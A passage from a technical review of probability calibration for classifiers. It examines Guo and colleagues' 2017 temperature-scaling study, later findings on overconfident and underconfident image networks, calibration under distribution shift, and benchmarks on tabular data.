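| Platt scaling on probabilities | 2 | Sigmoid in the probability; cannot leave predictions unchanged | None if the slope is positive | Yes |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Curve that can treat low and high risks differently | None | Yes |
| Spline calibration | Depends on the smoothness penalty | Smooth curve | Can change it | Yes |
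| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Steps | Ties and reversals | Yes |
| Bayesian binning | Many binnings, averaged | Many small steps | Ties and reversals | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step; the data set the number | Rising steps, often ending at 0 and 1 | Ties | Yes |
| Centred isotonic regression | As isotonic regression | Joined straight lines | Ties only at the ends | Yes |
| Venn-Abers prediction | Two isotonic fits per new case | Rising steps that never reach 0 or 1 | Ties | Yes |
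| Vector scaling | 2K | One straight line per class | Can change the predicted class | Yes |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | Each class depends on all the others | Can change the predicted class | Yes |

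## What did the 2017 study of neural networks find?

Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss, Yu Sun and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University presented their study at a machine learning conference in August 2017. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) had reported that neural networks predict well-calibrated probabilities. The Cornell group found that this was no longer true of the networks in use by 2017. They looked for the causes and compared six calibration methods on 19 combinations of dataset and network.

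### An old network and a newer one

Guo and colleagues start with two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes. One is LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998. The other is a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design with shortcuts between layers that make very deep networks trainable. LeNet misclassifies 44.9% of the test images and the ResNet 27.8%. But LeNet's average confidence is close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's is much higher. The expected calibration error (ECE), computed on confidence, is 4.85% for LeNet and 16.53% for the ResNet.

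LeNet was well calibrated only in comparison with the newer networks, and temperature scaling still reduced its ECE from 4.85% to 2.02%. The gap was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, which has similar images but only 10 classes. LeNet's ECE there was 3.02%, and four newer networks had between 3.28% and 4.60%. The newer networks made less than half as many errors, though, so their ECE was larger in proportion to their error rate. Guo and colleagues use the same ratio to explain why ECE was below 1% before any correction on two datasets where the networks made very few errors, house numbers and Reuters news articles.

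The "modern" networks in the study's title were state of the art around 2016. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that some newer image models were among the best calibrated.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time to find out what had changed since the 1990s, recording test error and ECE. To test depth, they varied the number of layers in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with 64 filters (pattern detectors) per layer. To test width, they kept 14 layers and varied the number of filters. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and ECE grew substantially with both depth and width, although larger networks can make fewer errors.

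The 2017 study attributes this overconfidence to the training loss. A large network eventually classifies almost every training image correctly, but its log loss on those images can keep falling. A correct prediction adds 0.105 to the loss at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%. Further training therefore raises the network's confidence. On new images the ResNet is still wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the extra confidence is unjustified.

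Batch normalization speeds up training by rescaling the signals inside a network to keep their range stable. In a 6-layer convolutional network, it slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration at both low and high learning rates. Guo and colleagues could not determine why.

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, the ECE kept falling as the penalty increased, well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. It rose slightly at the strongest settings, possibly because such a heavy penalty impedes training. Large weights can produce large logits, so it makes sense that penalizing them would restrain confidence. Developers had meanwhile reduced weight decay, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

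"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports that greater capacity and weak regularization are closely related to miscalibration, but says it "cannot claim causality". The caution is reasonable, because these trends arrived together and depend on one another. Batch normalization helped make very deep networks possible, and it seemed to regularize them, which is partly why developers cut back on weight decay. The experiments show that changing one setting changed the ECE in the networks tested, but not how much of the difference between LeNet and the ResNet each setting accounts for, or how it has its effect. The paper's conclusion is less careful, stating that these trends "have strong effects on network calibration" and leaving the reasons to future work.

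### Log loss gets worse while accuracy improves

In the most informative experiment, Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. They cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. At epoch 250, test error and test log loss both dropped sharply. Log loss then rose again, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

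An invented example shows how log loss can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose that partway through training, a network classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the true class a probability of 0.85 each time, and gives the true class 0.10 on the other 29. Its average log loss is 0.78. After more training, it classifies 73 images correctly, giving the true class 0.98 each time, but gives the true class only 0.01 on the other 27. Its average log loss is now 1.26, because each error adds twice as much loss as before.

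Guo and colleagues conclude that the network becomes more accurate as its probabilities become less reliable. At the time, researchers were puzzled that huge networks with little regularization still classified new cases well, when theory suggested they should overfit. In this account the networks do overfit, but the overfitting affects their probabilities rather than their error rate. Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, later described the same pattern by dividing a proper score into calibration error and refinement error. In image classification, calibration error tends to reach its minimum while refinement error is still falling.

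The temperature that best corrects the network also rises throughout training, as its predictions become more certain. A derivation in the study's supplement helps to explain what the temperature does. Take the logits of n calibration cases, and look for the probabilities q with the highest total entropy, meaning the least committed ones, that satisfy one condition:

Σᵢ (logit of the true class of case i) = Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ × zᵢₖ

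The left side adds up the logits of the true classes. The right side adds up the logits that one would expect for the true classes if q were correct. Guo and colleagues prove that the only solution is

qᵢₖ = exp(λzᵢₖ) / Σⱼ exp(λzᵢⱼ)

which is temperature scaling with T = 1/λ. The condition is also what one gets by setting the derivative of the log loss with respect to 1/T to zero, so both routes lead to the same temperature. An overconfident network violates it. It puts nearly all its probability on the highest logit in every case, which makes the right side large, but the true class is sometimes one with a lower logit. Raising T spreads the probabilities out until the two sides agree.

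### How the comparison worked

In the second half of the study, Guo and colleagues tested post-hoc calibration methods. They trained networks on six image datasets and four text datasets, fitted each method on a held-out set and measured the resulting calibration on a test set.

| Dataset | Classes | Training cases | Calibration cases | Test cases | Calibration cases per class (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
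| Birds (photographs of species) | 200 | 5,994 | 2,897 | 2,897 | 14 |
| Cars (make, model and year) | 196 | 8,041 | 4,020 | 4,020 | 21 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 598,388 | 6,000 | 26,032 | 600 |
| 20 News (news articles by topic) | 20 | 9,034 | 2,259 | 7,528 | 113 |
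| Reuters (news articles by topic) | 8 | 4,388 | 1,097 | 2,189 | 137 |
| SST binary (film reviews) | 2 | 6,920 | 872 | 1,821 | 436 |
| SST fine-grained (film reviews) | 5 | 544 | 1,101 | 2,210 | 220 |

The 544 training cases in the last row are probably a misprint, since the binary task draws on the same reviews and has 6,920.

The image networks were ResNets of various sizes, DenseNets (in which each layer receives the output of all earlier layers) and LeNet. For Birds and Cars, the group further trained networks already trained on ImageNet. For the news articles they used a small network that averages word vectors, and for the film reviews a recurrent network that follows the grammatical structure of each sentence. They tested five networks each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two on ImageNet and one on every other dataset, which gives 19 rows of results, 15 for images and 4 for text.

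The main measure was the confidence ECE with 15 equal-width bins. The supplement reports test error, log loss and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any single bin. According to the paper, the maximum error depends heavily on the binning and is poorly suited to small test sets. On the five-class film reviews, for instance, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised the maximum error from 27.85% to 44.75%, a gap that a bin with only a handful of reviews can produce.

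### What temperature scaling achieved

Most networks started with an ECE between 4% and 10%, and four of the five on CIFAR-100 were above that. This is a selection of the results, in percent, with the lowest value in each row in bold:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning | Bayesian binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
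| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | **1.26** | 1.32 | 25.49 | 4.99 | 2.66 | 5.46 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | **1.86** | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.77 | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | **1.85** | 3.00 | 21.13 | 5.22 | 4.34 | 4.12 |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 4.29 | **1.74** | 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.58 | **0.54** |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.28 | **0.14** | 0.22 |
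| 20 News | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 5.52 | **3.60** | 4.98 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | **0.66** | 1.58 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| SST binary | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | **1.65** | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| SST fine-grained | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 | **1.65** | 2.09 | 2.61 |

The study became famous for the result in the first row. Dividing every logit by the same number removed more than nine tenths of the ECE of a network with 100 classes, and did better than methods with many more parameters. Matrix scaling gave the same network a higher ECE than no correction.

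Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image rows in the results table of *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, although the paper says it beats every other method on the vision tasks. Histogram binning has the lowest ECE on Cars and SVHN, Bayesian binning on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-110, and vector scaling, narrowly, with two of the CIFAR-100 networks. The paper fairly describes temperature scaling as comparable to the other methods on text, but it does not have the lowest ECE on any of the four text tasks. Isotonic regression does best on both sets of film reviews. On Reuters, temperature scaling slightly increases the ECE, from 0.85% to 0.91%, and only vector scaling reduces it. The paper acknowledges the Reuters result and suggests that the network needed no correction or that the data split or binning affected the measurement.

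Where temperature scaling did worse than another method, the gap is often too small to mean much. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE above zero on a finite test set, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With 1,821 film reviews and an accuracy of 88%, chance alone produces an ECE of roughly 1.5%, so isotonic regression at 1.65% and temperature scaling at 1.84% are both close to what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get. The same rough estimate gives about 1% for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, so the 1.26% there is also close to the chance level, and the drop from 16.53% is far too large to be chance.

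Looking at all 19 rows together also gives a fairer picture than counting wins. The figures below are computed from the study's tables of ECE and log loss.

| Method | Mean ECE | Rows with the lowest ECE | Rows with the lowest log loss | Rows where log loss rose above the uncorrected network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.7% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Histogram binning | 2.4% | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 2 | 0 | 11 |
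| Bayesian binning | 2.7% | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.5% | 10 | 8, and 1 tie | 0 |
| Vector scaling | 1.7% | 3 | 8, and 1 tie | 2 |
| Matrix scaling (17 rows) | 9.2% | 0 | 2, and 1 tie | 10 |

The evidence for temperature scaling is stronger on log loss than on ECE. Temperature scaling lowered the log loss in all 19 rows, including Reuters, and in every row it had a lower log loss than all three binning methods. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE in 18 rows but raised the log loss in 11. The log loss of the binning methods did not follow the trends of their ECE, although the caption to the log loss table says that log loss roughly does.

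Part of that gap may be an artefact of how the software replaced probabilities of exactly 0. But binning also reduces accuracy when there are many classes. On Birds, histogram binning raised the test error from 22.5% to 55.0%. With 200 classes and 14 calibration images per class, each one-versus-rest map has very few positive cases to learn from, and the rescaled probabilities often favour the wrong class. Histogram binning's ECE of 4.34% on Birds is therefore for a classifier that is wrong more than half the time. On the binary film reviews, where this problem cannot arise, isotonic regression left the error almost unchanged (11.81% before and 11.75% after).

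Temperature scaling was also the easiest method to use. It needed only one extra layer, which multiplies the logits by 1/T. Vector scaling took at least a hundred times longer than temperature scaling to fit on CIFAR-100. The authors fixed a convergence fault in their released temperature scaling code after Berta and colleagues reported it.

### Is miscalibration "low dimensional"?

Guo and colleagues were surprised that temperature scaling did better than vector and matrix scaling, even though both include it as a special case. They concluded that the miscalibration of neural networks is "intrinsically low dimensional", meaning that very few parameters are enough to correct it.

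The main evidence comes from vector scaling, which has a separate slope for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. It could have shrunk the logits for "apple" much more than those for "train", but the fitted slopes were almost identical. Equal slopes have the same effect as a single temperature, so vector scaling and temperature scaling had nearly the same ECE (1.32% and 1.26%) and log loss (1.049 and 1.044). This fits the explanation of overconfidence above. If training inflates all the logits once the network has learned its training images, dividing them all by one number should largely undo the inflation.

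"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" also reports that histogram binning usually beat isotonic regression and Bayesian binning, although it is the simplest of the three. This depends on the measure, since histogram binning had a lower ECE than isotonic regression in 15 of 19 rows but a higher log loss in 17.

The failure of matrix scaling is only weak evidence that a single temperature is enough. The method had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images on CIFAR-100, and 40,200 parameters to 2,897 images on Birds, so it would have overfitted whatever the shape of the miscalibration. CIFAR-10 is a better test because matrix scaling has only 110 parameters there, also fitted to 5,000 images. It had the lowest log loss of all the methods for two of the five networks, though the gains over temperature scaling were small (0.205 against 0.210 for the ResNet-110). This suggests that a single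 temperature did not correct all the miscalibration on CIFAR-10. The datasets with more classes had too few calibration images per parameter to show whether the same was true there.

Confidence ECE can miss errors that differ between classes. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) examined a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling. Its confidence was close to calibrated, but its probabilities for two individual classes were off in opposite directions, which no single temperature can correct. Kull and colleagues also dispute the claim that calibration maps with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small calibration set even with regularization.

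The claim also does not hold equally for every network. In later CIFAR-10 experiments by Berta and colleagues (*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*), vector scaling improved the log loss of a ResNet-110 by 0.150 and temperature scaling improved it by 0.149. For LeNet, the older network, the improvements were 0.076 with vector scaling and 0.023 with temperature scaling. A single temperature may suit networks whose main fault is inflated logits, while networks with other faults may need a different correction.

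### The conditions behind the result

The base networks could fit their training data almost perfectly. The explanation for overconfidence depends on this, because the logits keep growing only when few training errors remain to limit them. A model that fits its training data poorly might be miscalibrated in some other way, and the study gives no reason to expect that a single temperature would correct it.

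Nine of the ten datasets had more than two classes, and five had at least 20. With more than two classes, it is natural to measure a network's confidence in its top choice, and the binning methods are at a disadvantage because they calibrate each class separately against the rest. This disadvantage disappears with two classes. Much of temperature scaling's advantage over isotonic regression comes from the multiclass datasets. On the one binary task, isotonic regression had a slightly lower ECE than temperature scaling (1.65% against 1.84%) but a slightly higher log loss (0.291 against 0.274).

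That binary task also provides little evidence about whether a correction needs an intercept. Temperature, vector and matrix scaling had the same ECE, log loss and test error on it, to every digit reported. This would be expected if the network's average prediction was already about right, leaving the extra parameters nothing to correct. The result would be different for a model that overestimated everyone's risk.

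The calibration sets had between 872 and 25,000 cases. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so 872 cases were enough in this study. However, those cases were film reviews, and both positive and negative reviews were common. A set of 872 patients would contain only about 26 events if 3% of them had one. Guo and colleagues did not vary the size of the calibration set, so their results do not show how few cases each method needs. The tables give a single figure for each combination of dataset, network and method, with no confidence intervals.

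The 2017 paper also states its assumption that the training, calibration and test cases all come from the same distribution. Most of its datasets meet this assumption because each was made by randomly dividing one collection. Hospitals rarely have this guarantee when they apply a model to next year's patients or to patients at another hospital.

All ten datasets in the study consist of images or text, and none is a table of measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. None of the base models is a logistic regression or a collection of decision trees.

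## Do those findings hold for newer deep networks?

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern networks were overconfident and that a single temperature corrected most of the error. They fitted and tested it on data from the same collections. Later researchers found that some newer image networks are underconfident. A single temperature still corrects most of the error in these networks, but it can do harm when new images look different from those in the calibration set.

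### Newer image networks err in both directions

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They fitted a temperature for each on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the ECE on 40,000 others. Several of the most accurate networks were also among the best calibrated, even before temperature scaling. They included vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a language model processes words.

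Larger networks were still less well calibrated, as Guo and colleagues had reported, but the effect was weak. A large vision transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. The amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. One ResNet had an ECE after temperature scaling of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% when pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images.

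Most of these networks were still slightly overconfident. The exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was clearly underconfident and was the only family trained with label smoothing. This technique changes the training targets so that the true class gets a probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1 and the other classes share the rest. Minderer and colleagues then trained one network several times with different amounts of smoothing. Smoothing lowered its confidence, but after temperature scaling the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE. Label smoothing therefore lowers confidence much as a temperature does, but by an amount that isn't fitted to the data.

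Underconfidence has since appeared in other networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three image networks from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs, using 45,000 ImageNet photographs for testing and 5,000 for calibration. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the test images correctly, but its confidence was too low, giving an ECE of 9.4%. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer. For ConvNeXt, this required a temperature below 1, which raises confidence.

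Hekler and colleagues present this as a contradiction of the 2021 results, in which accuracy and calibration improved together. But the 2021 study also included an underconfident family of networks and a likely reason for it, so the two studies are easier to reconcile than Hekler and colleagues suggest. Many recent training methods deliberately limit confidence, and in the 2021 experiment one such technique alone made a network underconfident. Hekler and colleagues did not test causes, but they list network design, pretraining data and regularization as candidates.

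Comparing the ECE of networks with different accuracy also needs care. Minderer and colleagues showed that chance inflates the ECE more for less accurate networks, especially with more bins. In one group of ResNets, the number of bins determined whether the ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased. This inflation is too small to explain the gap between 9.4% and 3.8%.

According to the research that Mattei and Loureiro review, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, both when predicting the next word and when answering questions. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse. Berta and colleagues suggest that pretraining and fine-tuning differ because a large model often sees each pretraining example only once, so it has little chance to overfit, while fine-tuning usually goes over a much smaller dataset many times.

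### Why it can pay to train past the lowest log loss

Many developers guard against overfitting by early stopping. They measure the log loss on held-out validation cases after every epoch and keep the version of the network with the lowest loss. Berta and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this rule picks the wrong version if a calibration step follows. Log loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, and a calibration map can remove only the calibration error.

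These invented numbers show the problem:

| Epoch | Refinement error | Calibration error | Log loss | Log loss after perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 120 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Early stopping keeps epoch 60, but calibration error was lowest at epoch 20 and refinement error was lowest at epoch 120. Epoch 120 is the best choice for a developer who plans to fit a temperature, although its log loss is the highest of the three.

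The two errors diverge because training keeps raising the network's confidence after it has learned its training images, while it can still be getting better at telling the classes apart. In the 2017 study, one ResNet's log loss rose as its error rate fell. The later version of that network was therefore the better classifier, and temperature scaling could correct its main fault, overconfidence.

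Berta and colleagues fit a temperature to the validation set after every epoch and keep the model from the epoch with the lowest log loss *after* scaling. This requires hundreds of fits, so they wrote a faster routine that repeatedly halves the interval containing the temperature that minimizes log loss.

They tested the rule on two ResNets and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN house numbers), training for 300 epochs and repeating each run ten times. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping significantly improved the test log loss. Choosing the epoch by the loss after scaling improved it further, and more consistently than choosing the epoch with the best accuracy.

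The evidence is weaker for small datasets. Berta and colleagues also tested the rule on 196 tabular datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 cases, using boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network. It helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were noisier and less clear on small or easy ones. They used a single validation set to choose the best of 30 model configurations, choose the epoch and fit the temperature, so chance affects all three choices when that set is small.

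Berta and colleagues proved that this problem also occurs in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where the penalty strength that minimizes refinement error generally differs from the one that minimizes calibration error.

### When one temperature is enough

The same paper gives a condition under which temperature scaling removes all of the calibration error. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the measurements in each follow a normal distribution with its own mean and the same covariance, and the model's logit is a weighted sum of the measurements. The model's expertise *a* determines its error rate, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −a/2. Its confidence level *c* grows in proportion to the weights. The model is calibrated exactly when c = a. Otherwise, dividing the logits by c/a calibrates it without changing the refinement error.

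For example, a model with a = 2 has an error rate of 16%. If its weights are twice as large as they should be, c is 4 and the right temperature is 4/2 = 2. Scaling by this temperature changes a prediction of 98% to 88%.

The proof only works if the two classes are balanced. If one class is rarer, the correction also needs an intercept, and with more than two classes the same reasoning leads to matrix scaling. So the theory doesn't imply that a single temperature will be enough for a network with 100 classes, and how close it comes has to be measured in experiments.

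Kull and colleagues tested this in 2019 on 14 combinations of network and image dataset, with 5,000 or 6,000 calibration images each. They fitted matrix scaling with the same penalties as Dirichlet calibration and chose the penalty strength by cross-validation within the calibration set. The penalties let matrix scaling use its extra freedom only where the calibration images clearly support it. The table compares the log loss for some of the networks. The last column, computed from the others, divides the improvement from temperature scaling by the improvement from matrix scaling.

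| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Penalized matrix scaling | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.358 | 0.209 | 0.204 | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 1.694 | 1.092 | 1.074 | 97% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional network | 1.641 | 0.942 | 0.961 | 103% |
| SVHN, convolutional network | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.138 | 81% |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 2.784 | 2.650 | 2.487 | 45% |
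| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.823 | 0.800 | 0.743 | 29% |

Penalized matrix scaling had a lower log loss than temperature scaling for 11 of the 14 networks, including five of the six on CIFAR-100, where unpenalized matrix scaling had failed in 2017. But the gain was small for the ResNets and large only for LeNet, the oldest design.

For eight of the 14 networks, the extra entries that connect different classes held information about which classes the network confuses with each other. When Kull and colleagues set these entries to zero after fitting, the results for those eight networks got significantly worse. The results for the other six barely changed, because the penalty had already pushed the entries close to zero.

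Temperature scaling can't shift probability specifically from "cat" to "dog". Mattei and Loureiro proved that, among all predictions with a given entropy (a measure of overall uncertainty), the temperature-scaled one is closest to the original. The method thus sets how uncertain a prediction is and changes as little else as possible. Moving probability between particular classes takes a more flexible map, such as a linear one, which can also raise or lower accuracy.

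In a second experiment, Kull and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked much better on neural networks than on classifiers in general. They tested 11 kinds of classifier on 21 public multiclass tabular datasets, many of them small, and ranked six calibration methods and the uncalibrated output by log loss, with 1 as the best rank. Temperature scaling had an average rank of 2.9 on a simple neural network, 5.5 on naive Bayes and 5.9 on boosted trees. Its average across all 11 classifiers was 4.6, compared with 2.9 for beta calibration and 2.3 for Dirichlet calibration.

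### What happens when classes overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that even the best possible temperature fails for networks that have memorized their training data and are very confident near every training case. The proof assumes that some classes overlap, so that the same image could belong to either of two classes.

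An invented example with ten classes shows the mechanism. Half of the images clearly belong to one class. Each of the others is equally likely to belong to either class in a fixed pair, such as wolf and husky. For every image, the network assigns 99% probability to one class and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other nine. It classifies all the clear images and half of the ambiguous ones correctly, so its accuracy is 75%.

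| Predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected: 99% for the predicted class | 1.71 |
| Best temperature: 75%, and 2.8% for each other class | 1.11 |
| Best possible calibration map: 75%, and 25% for the other class in the pair | 0.56 |
| True probabilities for each image | 0.35 |

The confidence ECE after temperature scaling is 0, because 75% of the predictions made at 75% confidence are correct. The probabilities are still poor, since temperature scaling can only spread the remaining 25% evenly over the nine other classes, when all of it belongs to one. With 1,000 classes, the log loss after temperature scaling would be 2.29, while the best map would still reach 0.56. With two classes, temperature scaling would do as well as the best map, because there is only one other class.

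Chidambaram and Ge's theorem describes the same growth with the number of classes, so it doesn't show that temperature scaling fails with only two classes. The theorem is also about the distance between the predicted and true probabilities for each case. In the example, that distance includes the gap between 0.56 and 0.35, which no post-hoc method can remove because the network gives clear and ambiguous images the same prediction.

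Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. In one, they trained a network to separate two overlapping groups and reported a log loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling. But a very high temperature turns every prediction into 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69, so the fitted temperature can't have been close to the best one. The same happened on CIFAR-100 without any added label noise, where they reported 5.50 and uniform predictions would score 4.61. A likely cause is that their fitting routine followed the 2017 implementation, whose released code had a convergence fault. The results therefore can't show how much worse the best temperature is than Mixup, the alternative they recommend. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. When they blended four or more images at a time, the networks became underconfident.

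### More flexible methods on photographs and medical images

Hekler and colleagues compared temperature scaling with three more flexible methods. On ImageNet, spline calibration and a form of isotonic regression that preserves accuracy had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six networks. Ensemble temperature scaling, the weighted mix that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, improved very little on temperature scaling for the newer networks.

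The ranking changed on medical images. Hekler and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four datasets:

- 780 breast ultrasound images, benign or malignant
- more than 5,500 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes
- 109,309 retinal scans in four classes

Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable methods across the four datasets. Calibration helped about as much on the skin images as it had on photographs, but it helped less on the other three datasets. A shortage of calibration cases could explain this for the breast images, where the ECE is also very noisy, but it can't explain it for the retinal scans. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which are built on convolutions (pattern detectors that slide over the image), were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers on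 all four datasets, whereas transformers had been among the best calibrated in the 2021 study.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

A correction fitted on past images may not suit new ones. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks, fitted a temperature on ordinary validation cases and then tested on altered ones. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. In Criteo, a table of 37 million online advertisements with clicks as the outcome, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. These changes alter the inputs but not the outcomes, unlike a change in event rate between hospitals.

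Each cell in the table gives the median confidence ECE, in percent, over all the altered versions of a dataset, followed by the 75th percentile.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Criteo | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, the old temperature was better than none, but it left a large error at the stronger distortions. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks held up better. On Criteo, the only tabular dataset of the three and the only one with a yes-or-no outcome, temperature scaling made calibration worse and raised the median log loss from 0.79 to 0.83. About a quarter of the cases were positive, so predicting 25% every time would have given a log loss of 0.56.

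On altered inputs, temperature scaling seems to help or harm largely depending on whether the fitted temperature is above or below 1. Altered inputs usually make a network overconfident, because its accuracy drops faster than its confidence. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and offsets part of this overconfidence, while one below 1 raises confidence and adds to it. Suppose an underconfident network is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives 70% confidence, and a fitted temperature below 1 raises that confidence to 80%. If blurred images then reduce accuracy on these cases to 65%, the original confidence is too high by 5 percentage points and the corrected confidence by 15.

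This would explain the Criteo result if the fitted temperature was below 1, which is plausible because the network saw each training case only once and had little opportunity to become overconfident. It also fits Hekler and colleagues' results for the underconfident networks. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the ECE of the uncorrected newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Minderer and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their underconfident family, and warned that such networks are not better calibrated in general but have low confidence that happens to suit harder images.

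Temperature scaling removes this accidental advantage. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 3.4 at the strongest. For ConvNeXt, it improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a ResNet misclassified them. The older ResNet and vision transformer benefited on both. Even so, the newer networks had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, including on the hardest images. The more flexible maps' advantage over temperature scaling shrank as the distortion grew. At the strongest level, temperature scaling did better than isotonic regression and splines for the vision transformer.

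The choice of network can thus matter more than the choice of calibration map. Minderer and colleagues compared different networks and found that those with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally remained the best on altered images. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to altered data, but they compared methods applied to the same type of network.

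Fine-tuning on medical images seems to undo part of that robustness. Hekler and colleagues distorted the skin photographs in 15 ways, some of them typical of clinical pictures, such as black corners or printed characters. The ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on distorted ImageNet photographs. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on very many similar images rather than from the design of the networks. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the distorted skin images, so starting from a good network helped.

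## Which methods work best on tabular data?

Most of the evidence comes from neural networks that classify images, whereas clinical researchers usually fit risk models to tabular data. In two large benchmarks on tabular data, both from the same research group, corrections with an intercept, and sometimes a little curvature, did slightly better than temperature scaling, but no correction helped much on average. Smaller studies have recommended other methods, including isotonic regression.

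### A benchmark of 104 yes-or-no datasets

For *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta and colleagues used TabRepo, a public store of predictions from models trained on many tables. They took 104 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome and seven models: logistic regression, random forests, three kinds of boosted trees (CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost) and two neural networks. With three test sets per dataset, this gave 2,184 experiments. Each experiment had four steps:

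1. Divide the dataset into ten parts and set one aside as the test set.
2. Split the rest into eight folds and train eight copies of the model, each on seven folds. Each copy then predicts the fold it has not seen.
3. Pool these predictions and fit the calibration map on them.
4. Apply the map to the test set and record how much the Brier score and log loss change.

Pooling makes the calibration set about nine tenths the size of the dataset, so a table with 1,000 rows supplies 900 calibration cases, compared with 200 if a fifth of the rows are set aside. The same pooled predictions had already been used to choose the model's settings and, for most models, to decide when to stop training. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause overfitting, but the corrections still improved scores on the test sets.

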